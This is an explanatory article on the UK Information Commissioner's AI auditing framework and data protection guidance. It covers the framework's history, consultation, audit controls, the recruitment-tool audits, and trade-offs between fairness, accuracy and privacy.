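# The UK Information Commissioner's AI auditing framework and its Guidance on AI and data protection

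## What is the AI auditing framework, and how was it made?

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the AI auditing framework to check whether organisations obey the law when they use artificial intelligence on personal data. The ICO developed most of the framework in public between late 2018 and July 2020. The framework has three outputs: procedures for the ICO's own auditors and investigators, a public document called "Guidance on AI and data protection", and a toolkit for organisations to audit themselves.

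### The regulator and the law

The ICO oversees data protection and freedom of information in the UK. Until 30 September 2026 it was a corporation sole, a legal form in which one office-holder, here the Information Commissioner, holds all of a body's powers. The Information Commission then took over. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) describes the successor as a body corporate whose executive and non-executive members make decisions collectively. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provided for the change, which did not alter the regulator's role or powers. The ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025) explains that references to the Commissioner in UK law now mean the Commission.

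John Edwards, the last Commissioner, resigned on 19 June 2026, according to the ICO, and the Information Commission then took over with an interim chief executive and no permanent chair. In late November the government launched a review of the Commission's culture, accountability and governance under the barrister Karon Monaghan KC, who should report in early 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026). The framework's documents still carry the old name, ICO.

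The relevant law is the UK GDPR, the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, together with the Data Protection Act 2018. Its basic principles require anyone who uses personal data to have a legal ground for doing so, treat people fairly and be open with them. They must also stick to the purpose for which they collected the data, hold no more of it than they need (data minimisation), keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. The accountability principle requires organisations to be able to show that they comply.

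Most of these duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions, as a cloud company often does. Before a controller uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk, it must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). This is a written account of the risks and how the controller will address them.

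### From a fellowship to a blog

The ICO appointed Reuben Binns as its first postdoctoral research fellow in AI in November 2018 (the date is from ITPro's *ICO seeks expert input on AI regulation*). The fellowship was for two years, and UKAuthority reported that its purpose was to investigate a framework for auditing algorithms. Binns had studied philosophy at Cambridge, taken a doctorate at Southampton and worked as a computer science researcher at Oxford. In a later piece for Manchester Digital, he wrote that he read technical reports on AI systems mentioned in organisations' DPIAs, then briefed colleagues on whether the proposed safeguards were good enough. He also ran workshops for data protection officers and software engineers, and found it hard to align their ways of thinking. The framework was his main project, and he built the audit procedures with the ICO's assurance and investigations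 teams, who would have to use them.

Simon McDougall, the ICO's executive director for technology policy and innovation, opened the project to outsiders on 18 March 2019. In *A call for participation* (McDougall, 2019), he asked data scientists, app developers and company heads to comment before the ICO had settled its views, so that the framework would work in real situations. He expected a formal consultation paper by January 2020 and the final framework by that spring. Both were only weeks or months late.

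About a week later, Binns and Valeria Gallo, a technology policy adviser at the ICO, published the design in *An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It had two components. The first, governance and accountability, covered the measures an organisation needs in order to comply at all. The second was a set of AI-specific risk areas, each with the risks that AI might create and adequate ways of managing them. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin counted eight such areas and read the governance component as aimed at boards and senior leaders, who would have to ask whether their existing risk management could cope with AI.

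The framework separates who is responsible for an AI system from what can go wrong inside it. A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants could do well on either and badly on the other. Governance covers whether the bank's directors approved the model and would hear if it was failing. The risk areas cover whether the model is accurate enough and whether it lets an attacker recover details of past customers.

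The ICO then worked through its material on a blog. A typical post, such as Binns and Gallo's *Fully automated decision making AI systems*, took a single problem and invited readers to comment below or send an email. By October 2019 there were eleven topics:

- meaningful human review in systems that are not fully automated
- the accuracy of AI outputs, and how to measure it
- known security risks that AI makes worse
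- explaining AI decisions to the people they affect
- human bias and discrimination
- trade-offs
- privacy attacks on AI models
- data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques
- fully automated decisions and the right to human intervention
- DPIAs
- the exercise of individual rights

McDougall closed the series that month with *AI Auditing Framework Call for Input*, which returned to governance. He wrote that boards could not delegate these issues to data scientists, because the answers depended on where an organisation used a system, on whom, and under what other rules. Organisations often told the ICO that they had no appetite for data protection risk, but he thought zero risk was unlikely to be achievable with AI. An organisation would often have to balance requirements such as accuracy and fairness, and one that tolerated no risk might be unable to use AI at all. He recommended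 using the DPIA to guide such decisions, and mentioned a large technology firm that had made DPIAs compulsory for every project involving personal data, even where the law did not require one.

### The 2020 draft and its critics

The draft came out on 19 February 2020 under the title "Guidance on the AI auditing framework". Its layout was new. The law firm Slaughter and May (2020) noticed that the eight risk areas had gone, although most of the same points were still there. In their place the ICO's *Guidance on the AI auditing framework* had four parts, which followed the principles of data protection law:

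1. accountability and governance, including DPIAs
2. lawfulness, fairness and transparency, including the performance of AI systems and discrimination
3. security and data minimisation
4. individual rights, including rights over automated decisions

The ICO kept the governance component as part one and spread the risk areas over the other parts. The new order suited lawyers and auditors, who start from a legal duty and ask what might breach it, but an engineer starting from a technical fault had to search more.

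The ICO (2020) asked the public whether it had pitched each part at the right level and whether the suggested controls (measures against a stated risk) were useful. It first set a deadline of 1 April, then moved it to 1 May because of the coronavirus pandemic. In its summary of the results, the ICO counted 65 responses, 48 through the survey and 17 as separate documents. Twenty came from the private sector, two from the public sector and one from the third sector. The ICO could not place 30 of them in any sector, so it is hard to tell from the figures who was pleased.

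On the whole the survey replies were favourable. Thirty-three respondents found the draft clear and 15 did not; 40 found the risk statements and example controls useful, against 9. Views of the separate parts were cooler:

| Part of the draft | Just right | Too vague | Too detailed | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About this guidance | 32 | 11 | 5 | – |
| Accountability and governance | 22 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
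| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | 21 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Security and data minimisation | 27 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Individual rights | 25 | 15 | 5 | 4 |

Some rows add up to 49 or 50, although the ICO reported 48 survey replies. In every part, at least twice as many people wanted more detail as wanted less. Many readers evidently wanted something closer to a definitive list of controls, which the ICO had warned in the draft it could not offer because many controls depend on context.

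One of the fuller replies came from Horizon, a digital economy research institute at the University of Nottingham. In *Response to ICO consultation on the draft AI auditing framework guidance*, McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020) first objected that the title implied a document about auditing AI systems, while the contents were overwhelmingly about showing compliance with data protection law. They also couldn't tell who the intended readers were, because some passages seemed to be written for the builders of AI systems and others for the people who supervise them. They wanted a formal structure that clearly showed the components of an audit, and shorter headings in place of the ICO's long questions.

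McAuley and colleagues' most practical point was about small firms, many of which buy standard AI services from companies such as Microsoft and have very little influence over the algorithm or the training data. They asked whether the supplier is then a controller, a processor or a mere "facilitator", and what a small buyer should look for. They also wanted the ICO to discuss whether a business needs AI at all, when a simpler program or a manual process might do. They still ticked "yes" when asked if the risk statements and controls were useful.

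### What the ICO changed

Horizon got some of what it asked for. The ICO added a glossary of technical terms and a note at the start of each part on who should read it, but kept the long questions as headings. It told small buyers that an organisation buying an AI service must choose one that lets it honour people's rights, and that a badly designed service does not reduce its duties. The ICO postponed the question of who is controller and who is processor when several companies share the work, promising to take it up with the government and in a 2021 revision of its cloud computing guidance. This left small firms with the whole duty and little leverage over their suppliers.

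Other respondents pointed out that the draft treated a DPIA as compulsory whenever AI processes personal data, although the law requires one only where high risk is likely. The ICO accepted this but still expected the vast majority of AI systems that use personal data to need a DPIA. An organisation that decides it does not need one has to document why.

The ICO also gave up the term "trade-offs", which it had used as a blog topic and as a heading in the draft, in favour of "competing interests". It now thought "trade-offs" misleading because the term could suggest that an organisation may trade away one legal obligation for another. The ICO also dropped a worked mathematical example of how to weigh such interests after several respondents doubted that anyone could use it in practice, and admitted that the example was less helpful than it had first thought.

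The ICO also eased the duty on companies that train models for others. The draft made them responsible for ensuring that their clients' use of a model did not expose personal data from the training set. Respondents called that unreasonable, and the final wording makes the companies responsible for assessing and mitigating the risk. Critics also pointed out that a system could satisfy the ICO's fairness advice and still break the Equality Act 2010, the UK's main anti-discrimination law. The ICO agreed and added warnings about this.

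The ICO rejected other objections. Some respondents argued that "faceprints", the templates that a facial recognition model makes from people's faces, are not personal data because only that model can read them. The ICO replied that faceprints still identify people within the model, and that when an organisation uses them to single someone out, they are special category data, which is sensitive data that the law protects with extra conditions. Others doubted that the ICO had the power to audit algorithms. It replied that, in its view, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows it in some cases to recover and analyse an AI system itself.

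The ICO published the final text on 30 July 2020 as "Guidance on AI and data protection". It did not explain the new title in its summary, but the title addresses Horizon's complaint because it describes the contents and does not suggest an audit manual. In *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*, McDougall credited two years of research and consultation by Binns and the ICO's AI team. Binns left soon afterwards and became an associate professor at the University of Oxford from 1 October (University of Oxford, 2020).

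The four parts stayed largely the same, but the list of outputs grew. In February the ICO had named two: its own audit tools and procedures, and the guidance. Each section of the guidance ended with tables of risks and controls to help organisations audit themselves. By the summer the ICO had assigned self-auditing to a separate toolkit, which had not yet been released when Slaughter and May reviewed the guidance that September. The ICO has since revised the guidance once, in March 2023, after UK industry asked for clearer requirements on fairness.

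### What legal weight it carries

Several respondents had been unsure whether they were reading an interpretation of the law or advice on good practice. The guidance contains both, so the ICO distinguished them by using "must" for legal obligations and "should" for good practice that the law does not strictly require. For example, organisations must carry out a DPIA for a high-risk system, while the ICO regards one as good practice for a new project with no such risk.

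The guidance is not a statutory code, meaning a code that legislation directs the regulator to write, though one on AI is now in preparation. The ICO's *About this guidance* states that there is no penalty for ignoring the good practice recommendations, provided organisations find another way to comply with the law. The guidance is also written for the ICO's own auditors, who work from the same text, and this dual audience puzzled respondents in 2020. Under the accountability principle, an organisation that does not follow a "should" recommendation needs to be ready to show an auditor that its alternative complies with the law.

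The ICO also said it was not trying to write ethical or design principles for AI. The guidance covers only compliance with data protection law, which already includes some proposed principles of AI ethics. Equality law and sector-specific rules apply separately, so an organisation could follow every recommendation and still break another law.

"Explaining decisions made with AI", a separate document that the ICO wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and published in May 2020, covers how to explain an AI decision to the person it affects. The auditing guidance adds some advice on explaining a system to the staff who oversee it, and the ICO recommends reading the two together. Slaughter and May found the new guidance clear and easy to follow, but warned that the many layers of guidance from the ICO, the financial regulator, the European Commission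 and others were becoming difficult for organisations to manage.

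## How does the framework turn legal duties into checks an auditor can make?

The ICO breaks a broad duty, such as treating people fairly, into particular risks because an auditor cannot check directly whether a company meets it. It attaches to each risk some measures that leave evidence, such as a signed assessment or a log of complaints. For example, suppose an employer that receives thousands of job applications buys a tool that scores CVs. The vendor has trained the tool on the CVs of past applicants and runs it on its own servers.

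### Who is responsible for what

An auditor first has to know which company is responsible for each use of the data. In its 2020 draft, the ICO based this on who makes the main decisions in practice, even if the contract calls the vendor a processor. It considered each stage of an AI system separately, so a company can be a controller at one stage and a processor at another.

The vendor is the controller for training because it decided which CVs to train on, what the model should predict, which features of a CV to use and how to test the result before the employer was involved. When the tool scores the employer's applicants, the employer is normally the controller and the vendor its processor. A processor may still choose technical details such as the programming language, the storage format and the cloud set-up.

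The vendor may be a joint controller of the scoring if the employer cannot adjust the balance between rejecting good candidates and passing weak ones, or remove a feature it objects to. The vendor also becomes a controller if it keeps the applicants' CVs to improve its own model. It then needs its own legal ground and the employer's agreement, because a processor may act only on the employer's instructions. If the employer runs the model on its own computers and the vendor never sees the applicants' data, the employer is the only controller of the scoring.

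Every controller also needs a legal ground, or lawful basis, for its use of the data. The ICO advised organisations to consider training and use separately, because the purposes and the effects differ. Training the tool on someone's old CV does not affect whether they get an interview, but using the finished tool to assess them may. For training, the vendor might rely on legitimate interests, the most flexible basis. It would have to identify the interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against those of the people whose CVs it uses. To show that it needs a particular detail, the vendor must do more than say the detail might improve the predictions.

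The employer could also rely on legitimate interests, unless it is a public authority carrying out its official tasks. Consent is harder to rely on because applicants must have a genuine choice, and someone who expects to lose the interview by refusing hardly has one. The contract basis covers steps a person requests before entering a contract, but only if the scoring is objectively necessary, and it would be unlikely to cover training the tool. The employer must choose a lawful basis before it starts processing the data and cannot change it later without good reason. It must also meet an extra condition if the tool handles special category data, such as health information.

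### The impact assessment, step by step

The employer records its reasoning in a DPIA, which it must finish before the tool scores any real applicants. The ICO's procedure starts with a description of where the CVs come from, how many people they concern, where the data goes, at what point a score affects someone, and whether applicants would expect any of this. The description must include margins of error that could make the scoring unfair. It also covers what people do in the process, at what stage, and whether they can overturn the tool's result.

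For a complicated system, the ICO suggested two versions, one for specialists and one in plainer language. The employer may reproduce a flow diagram from the vendor's manual but should generally not copy large parts of the vendor's literature. It should also seek the views of applicants or their representatives, unless it has a good reason not to.

The employer then has to show that using the tool is necessary and proportionate. Necessity means that the employer could not achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way, and the argument must rest on the tool's proven ability, not just its availability. Proportionality means weighing the employer's interest in faster hiring against the harm that errors or bias could do to applicants. The ICO suggested comparing human and algorithmic accuracy, which would require the employer to find out how often its own recruiters choose badly.

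The employer then lists the risks and gives each a score or level for how likely it is and how severely it would affect people. One risk might be that the tool marks down applicants with career gaps. For each risk, the employer looks for a remedy, such as collecting less data or letting applicants opt out, and asks its data protection officer for advice. It records whether it has eliminated, reduced or accepted the risk. If the residual risk (what remains after these measures) is still high, the employer must consult the ICO before going ahead.

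The employer should review the DPIA when circumstances change, for instance if applicants start writing their CVs to suit the tool. In March 2023, the ICO updated *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* with new material on what a DPIA needs to include.

The ICO wanted the DPIA to begin at the earliest stage of a project. In their 2020 machine learning workshop paper, *A Review of the UK-ICO's Draft Guidance on the AI Auditing Framework*, Kazim and Koshiyama pointed out that developers can hardly discuss margins of error before they have built a few models. They thought the same about data minimisation, since developers need to experiment to find out which data a model can do without. This is a good objection for the vendor, though a DPIA that starts with estimates and improves with testing would answer most of it. It matters less for the employer, who is buying a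 finished tool and can ask for the test results.

### Why not zero risk?

This procedure does not require the employer to eliminate the risk. In the draft, the ICO kept to McDougall's view that zero risk is unrealistic and added that the law does not require a "zero tolerance" approach. Any way of choosing between applicants, including having a manager read CVs, will turn away some good ones.

The law requires the employer to identify and manage the risks. A low risk does not excuse a breach, and if the employer cannot reduce a serious risk far enough, it may have to drop the tool. The term "risk appetite" is slightly misleading. In business it usually means the losses a company will accept for itself, but the risks in a DPIA fall mostly on the applicants, who have no say in how much risk the employer accepts.

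### From a risk to a control

The draft turned this reasoning into tables an auditor could use. Each table began with a risk statement and then listed three types of control. Preventative controls make the problem less likely, detective controls reveal it, and corrective controls fix it. One risk was that an organisation relies on the wrong lawful basis and so fails to meet the law's requirements. The last column applies the ICO's controls to the CV tool.

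| Type of control | Examples from the ICO's draft | For the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative | Justify the lawful basis in the DPIA; complete a legitimate interests assessment; train the staff involved | A dated assessment, finished before the first CV goes in |
| Detective | Monitor complaints and requests from individuals; check periodically that the purpose is still the same | A review showing that nobody has begun to use the scores for promotions |
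| Corrective | Change the system to fit the original basis; select a new basis and do the work it requires; retrain staff | A record of what went wrong and what changed |

An auditor can ask for proof of each item in such a table. The method is weakest where the proof is only a document, because a company can write a good policy and ignore it. Detective controls help because a complaints log or a periodic review shows whether anyone checked what happened after launch.

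The ICO treated security in the same way. A trained model can reveal facts about the people in its training data, even to someone who never sees that data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker feeds the model information they already have about a person and checks how confident its output is. Models tend to be unusually confident about examples from their training data, so a very confident output suggests that the person was in the training set. With a CV tool, a manager might learn in this way that a member of staff had applied for a job elsewhere.

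Other attacks recover new details. In one experiment the ICO described, researchers rebuilt faces from a facial recognition model, and human reviewers matched them to the right people with 95% accuracy. Some models, such as support vector machines, keep a few training examples inside them, so a vendor that sells one also passes on personal data.

The controls include monitoring queries for suspicious patterns, testing the defences regularly and recording any redesign after a problem. The vendor could also hide the model's confidence scores, but the employer may need them to judge how far to trust a result. Legal roles are simplest when the employer runs the model on its own computers, but this arrangement is one of the harder ones to secure because the vendor can no longer watch the queries easily and an attacker with access can inspect the model's workings.

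For data minimisation, the ICO suggested testing a model against others that use fewer features. If the employer's tool predicts just as well without applicants' postcodes, it should not use them. The vendor should also delete training data it no longer needs.

### The toolkit and the auditors' spreadsheet

The ICO later used the draft's pairing of risks and measures as the basis of the toolkit, a spreadsheet that it released as an alpha version in March 2021, a beta in July 2021 and version 1.0 in May 2022.

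The ICO also had a spreadsheet for its own auditors, which it released under freedom of information law. Each row gives a control, its objective, the risk if the control is missing, and the evidence an auditor might ask for. Many of the objectives differ for "buyers" and "builders". When a vendor updates a system, for example, the builder should keep its clients informed, and the buyer should understand how the change could affect people's data. Suggested evidence includes release notes and screenshots of notifications to clients. An auditor visiting the employer could ask to see the release notes for the last update to the scoring, then ask what the employer did after receiving them.

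For governance, the suggested evidence includes job descriptions, organisation charts and minutes of meetings where staff discussed privacy. Kazim and Koshiyama had complained that the draft didn't explain who its "decision-makers" were, and asked for a map of duties and risks to roles. The spreadsheet partly meets this request by separating buyers from builders and by including a question about whether the organisation has assigned particular jobs to particular people.

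The AI part of the ICO's public audit framework helps organisations prepare for an audit and covers much of the same material as the auditors' spreadsheet. Each entry gives a control measure, the risk, the article of the UK GDPR that the organisation might breach, and "ways to meet our expectations". Less essential steps appear as "options to consider". A steering group to oversee AI is an ordinary item in the spreadsheet but only an option in the public version, which is less demanding for small firms. The public version has no column of suggested evidence, so an employer preparing for an audit would benefit from reading both.

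### Can the ICO insist on an audit?

Audits can be voluntary or compulsory. In either case, the auditors assess whether the organisation complies with data protection law. The organisation then gets a report with recommendations, according to the ICO's *Thinking of using AI to assist recruitment* (2024). In a voluntary audit, these recommendations are not orders.

If an organisation declines an invitation to be audited, the regulator can compel an audit by serving an assessment notice under the Data Protection Act 2018. The notice can require the organisation to let auditors onto its premises, show them documents and equipment, and make staff available for interview. The regulator can issue an enforcement notice afterwards to force a change. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added powers to demand a technical report and to require people to attend interviews.

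### The recruitment audits of 2023 and 2024

The ICO's audits of recruitment tools show the method in use. Between August 2023 and May 2024, its auditors examined companies that develop or supply such tools, all with the companies' consent, and the ICO published the results in *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). The report does not name the companies, and the ICO did not explain how it chose them or say how many there were, beyond "several" in its announcement. Some tools searched for candidates, while others scored written applications or assessed people through games and interviews. The ICO excluded tools that use generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews.

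The auditors covered the same ten areas at each company, from contracts and security to human review. They read policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and studied design documents and management information. They issued 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. Privacy management came up most often, followed by DPIAs and risk management, according to *Recruiting the right AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Doyle Clayton.

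The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the remaining 3%, about nine, in part. This is limited evidence of improvement, because the companies had agreed to the audits and accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act. The ICO followed up with certain companies that had significant outstanding problems and confirmed that they had done some work towards fixing them. It did not report a similar check on the others.

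Many of the failings were about who was responsible for compliance. Several vendors called themselves processors when they were controllers, and some tried to pass all responsibility to the recruiters who used their tools. One had built a large database of candidates from job networking sites and data vendors, and its contracts with recruiters described it as a processor. The auditors disagreed, because no recruiter could have controlled work that the company did before it had any clients. At another company, the privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies for details, and those policies referred them back.

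Most vendors reused candidates' data to train, test or maintain their tools, and often could not show that this was compatible with the original purpose. One company claimed to keep candidate profiles for a year but restarted that period whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely. Another asked its own job applicants for consent and, if they refused, used their data anyway on the basis of legitimate interests. Some vendors guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, often without telling them.

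Most vendors had completed a DPIA before using their tool on personal data, but some wrote theirs afterwards or just before the auditors arrived. One company's DPIAs had unfinished answers, covered risks to the company instead of risks to people, and had not been reviewed since 2019 despite several significant changes to the tool. Almost no vendor had asked the wider public for its views.

Some vendors, however, followed good practice by giving each recruiter a separate version of the tool and training it only on that recruiter's candidates, under the recruiter's instructions. This made it much clearer that the vendor was a processor. It also addresses the problem in the running example, where the employer has no control over a model that the vendor shares among all its customers.

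The ICO advised recruiters to give vendors explicit written instructions covering the data to use, the purpose, the output and the safeguards. It also published questions to ask before buying a tool. This guidance is much closer to what Horizon had wanted for small buyers in 2020. Asking the questions may not be enough, however, because many contracts were based on the vendor's own template.

### The limits of this kind of audit

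The audits show that these failings existed, but not how common they are in the industry. The ICO used words such as "many" and "several" without totals, and companies that agree to an audit may differ from those that would refuse. The findings also describe each company only at the time of the visit.

The auditors checked whether and how vendors had tested their tools for accuracy and bias, but the ICO's account of its method does not mention running tests of its own. The auditors also did not follow applicants to see whether anyone suitable had missed a job. The ICO's *Key findings* from its 2026 study of employers have the same limit, because that study also looked at processes and not outcomes.

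Kazim and Koshiyama welcomed the draft overall but asked for case studies, templates, and more on machine learning other than supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The 2024 report supplied case studies for recruitment. Its coverage of the technology is still incomplete, as it includes no audit of a CV tool that uses generative AI.

Their larger doubt was whether data protection law is a suitable basis for auditing AI or needs adapting. The recruitment audits support both sides. The auditors had grounds under data protection law to ask about accuracy, bias and human review as well as privacy notices. But they also used that law to define what counted as a failing, so a vendor with careful records, clear contracts and a tool that is only modestly good at picking candidates could do rather well in such an audit.

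## How does the guidance judge fairness, and what if it conflicts with accuracy or privacy?

A CV-screening tool can be faultlessly documented and still reject the wrong applicants, so the ICO also expects organisations to assess their systems' outputs. It relies mainly on two concepts, fairness and accuracy, which have different meanings in data protection law and computer science.

### Two meanings of "fair" and "accurate"

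The fairness principle legally requires organisations to use personal data only in ways people would reasonably expect, and not in ways that harm them without justification. The ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023) applies this principle to both how an organisation handles the data and what happens to people as a result.

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of computer science that measures how a model distributes its predictions or errors between groups. A good score on such a measure does not establish that the processing is fair under data protection law. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* gives the example of an employer that checks whether its system has shortlisted a disproportionate number of women or men. The check does not assess the terms of the job or whether the candidates suit it. Annex A to the guidance (ICO, 2023) gives the starker example of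 a private company that scans thousands of faces a day in a public place, with no safeguards and no DPIA. Recognising every group equally well does not make the company's scanning lawful or fair.

The accuracy principle is also a legal duty: organisations must take reasonable steps to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date. Statistical accuracy is how often an AI system gives the right answer, measured on test data with known answers. The two overlap because a system's guess about a person is often personal data too. According to the ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), a system can satisfy the accuracy principle without being right every time, but the organisation's records should show that the outputs are guesses and where they came from. If a CV tool gives an applicant a low score, her file should not call her unsuitable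 as though that were a fact. She can also ask for a note disputing the guess. The ICO later drew the same distinction for generative AI, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Am I hallucinating?*

The fairness principle governs how often a system must be right. The ICO asks that a system be statistically accurate enough for its purpose, but gives no figure. It also warns against relying on one overall percentage. If 90% of the emails in an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but useless. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of cases marked positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of real positives that the system finds. If a CV screening tool has low precision, employers waste interviews on unsuitable candidates, and if it has low recall, good candidates miss a chance of the job.

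These measures need a reliable record of the right answers, which may not exist. Whether a social media post is offensive is a matter of opinion, so a system that scores well may only be matching the average view of the people who labelled the test data. *Statistical accuracy*, part of the ICO's public audit framework, therefore includes a control on whether organisations have labelled such datasets accurately and fairly.

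### Where bias comes from

In the 2020 draft, the ICO described a bank whose credit model gives women lower scores than men, and offered two main explanations. One was unbalanced data. If fewer women than men applied for loans in the past, the model mostly fits the patterns that predict whether men repay. It may then underrate women even if the women in the data repaid more often. The other was past discrimination. If prejudiced staff used to reject women, a model trained on their decisions will probably reject them too.

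A bank with too few women in its data can add more records of women. But if the records reflect prejudiced decisions, adding more of them would only reinforce the prejudice, so the bank has to alter the data, change how the model learns, or adjust the model after training.

Deleting gender from the data is unlikely to be enough, because other details, known as proxy variables, can stand in for it. Where more women than men work part-time, a model that uses working hours to recommend redundancies may end up selecting women. Machine learning makes the problem worse because it can find combinations of details that act as a proxy when no single one does. The ICO has since added other causes of bias to the guidance, including a badly chosen objective, such as a definition of the "best candidate" that contains assumptions about gender.

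A system can also get worse after launch, a problem known as drift. The ICO gave the example of a CV tool for a job whose required skills change every two years. The employer should expect to reassess at least that often whether the tool needs retraining. The ICO later distinguished three types of drift in Annex A. Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, such as when a speech system is used by people whose accents were not in its training data. Label drift is a change in how common each outcome is. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome.

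### Four measures and one set of loans

The draft grouped the mathematical measures of fairness into three categories, one of which covers two different tests:

- anti-classification: the model does not use protected characteristics (traits such as sex or race that the Equality Act 2010 covers) or, in stricter versions, their proxies
- outcome parity: the model gives each group the same proportion of good and bad outcomes
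- error parity: the model makes mistakes at the same rate for each group, counting either false positives or false negatives
- equal calibration: a given score means the same thing in each group, so that equal shares of the men and women in a "high" band actually repay

The draft spoke of equal "numbers" of outcomes and errors, but groups of different sizes have to be compared by rates.

An invented example shows how the measures conflict. A lender has 100 applicants from group A, 80 of whom would repay, and 100 from group B, 50 of whom would. Its model sorts them into a high and a low band, and the lender approves only those in the high band.

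| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 80 people, 72 repay (90%) | 20 people, 18 repay (90%) |
| Low band | 20 people, 8 would repay (40%) | 80 people, 32 would repay (40%) |
| Approved | 80% | 20% |
| Good payers refused | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Defaulters approved | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Precision | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Recall | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

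The model has equal calibration, because borrowers in the same band are equally likely to repay whichever group they are in. It also passes anti-classification if it uses neither group membership nor a proxy for it. But it fails outcome parity and both forms of error parity. A reliable borrower in group B is more than six times as likely to be refused as one in group A. A lender that checked only precision would see 90% for each group and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

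Better predictions would help, but they would not remove the conflict. Suppose a new model put 50 people from group B in the high band and 45 of them repaid. Precision would still be 90%, and recall would rise to 90%, the same as for group A. But the lender would now approve 5 of group B's 50 defaulters, or 10%, against 40% in group A. Calibration would also fail, since only 10% of group B's low band would repay. The ICO stated the general rule in the draft: equal calibration is incompatible with outcome or error parity except in rare cases where the groups' actual outcomes are the same. (A model that made no mistakes would also escape the conflict over errors.)

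The lender could force outcome parity by approving another 60 people at random from group B's low band. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 80%. On average, 24 of the 60 would repay and 36 would default, so the lender's total errors would rise from 50 to 62. Many of the people harmed would be in group B, because a loan harms a borrower who cannot repay it.

The ICO does not say which measure the lender should choose. The choice depends on the context and on other law, and the lender has to document its reasons. This approach is defensible, since a mistaken refusal and an unaffordable loan do different kinds of harm, and no formula can determine which matters more. But two lenders could choose opposite measures and both meet the documentation requirement. The current chapter is also less helpful than the draft, because the ICO has dropped the named categories and says only that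 some measures conflict.

In real lending, as the ICO points out in Annex A, nobody observes what happens to people whose credit applications fail. A lender could calculate its precision from the loans it made, but it could only estimate how many good payers it had refused.

### Collecting sensitive data to look for bias

An organisation needs to know which group each person belongs to before it can compare groups. Data protection law places no extra condition on using age or sex, but race, religion and sexual orientation are special category data, as is information about disability or pregnancy if it concerns a person's health. An employer can therefore test a CV tool for age bias on an ordinary lawful basis, but needs a further legal condition to test it for ethnic bias.

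No condition exists specifically for testing AI, so organisations have to find one that fits. In one ICO example, an employer asks a sample of applicants about their religion to see whether its tool underrates some of them. The employer can rely on a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 for monitoring equality of opportunity. A university researcher comparing facial recognition across ethnic groups can use the condition for research. If people originally consented to a different use of their data, the organisation has to ask for their consent again.

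Some vendors in the recruitment audits inferred candidates' ethnicity from their names. A deliberate inference of this kind counts as special category data even when it is wrong, so the rules for such data still apply.

The monitoring condition covers tests but not decisions about particular people. This limit matters most for disability, because a tool that ignores an applicant's disability may mark her down for the disability's effects on the rest of her CV. Taking her disability into account may be fairer, but the employer would need her explicit consent or a different condition based on substantial public interest. Annex A refers to a paper on this issue by Binns and Reuben Kirkham, *How could equality and data protection law shape AI fairness for people with disabilities?* Some methods of reducing bias need sensitive data only in training, while others also need it each time the system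 runs, and those are much harder to justify legally.

The 2025 Act keeps tight limits on solely automated decisions that use such data. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* says these decisions are allowed with explicit consent. Without it, a substantial public interest condition must apply, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

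### A separate test under the Equality Act

Meeting the data protection test for fairness does not guarantee compliance with the Equality Act 2010, or vice versa. The bank that gives women lower scores appears to discriminate, but it might have a defence under the Act if its system is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A bank that trained separate models for men and women might make more accurate predictions for both and still break equality law. The lender that approves 60 extra people because they belong to group B would also need advice on equality law if that group is protected.

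Respondents to the 2020 consultation told the ICO that not every disparity is unlawful discrimination, and that some of its algorithmic fairness techniques would not reduce the risk of breaking discrimination law. The current guidance warns organisations not to rely on these techniques to comply with equality law, and refers them to the equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, for advice. The warning is correct, but developers still have to apply two legal tests to one model without a worked example that covers both. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the wider legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused".

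The fairness principle is broader than the Equality Act in that it also protects people who share no protected characteristic. A system that treats almost everyone fairly still breaches the principle if it treats one person unfairly. None of the four measures would detect that, because three of them compare groups and anti-classification checks only whether the model uses protected characteristics or their proxies.

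### Accuracy against privacy

Fairness can also conflict with privacy, for example when a bank needs more data about women to make fewer mistakes about them. In a July 2019 blog post, Binns and Gallo described the general problem that more data can make an AI system more accurate, but collecting it erodes people's privacy.

The draft suggested that an organisation choose between possible versions of its system by plotting them on a graph, with statistical accuracy on one axis and privacy on the other. The best available versions form a curve, which economists call a production-possibility frontier. Where the curve flattens, a large loss of privacy adds very little accuracy, and anyone who chose a system there would have to justify it. Managers could also set minimum levels for accuracy and privacy. For example, an employer might require at least 80% accuracy and refuse to use information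 from outside the CV. If one tool reaches 85% by reading applicants' social media and another reaches 75% using only the CV, neither is acceptable, and the employer should look for other methods or data, redefine the problem, or give up on using AI for it.

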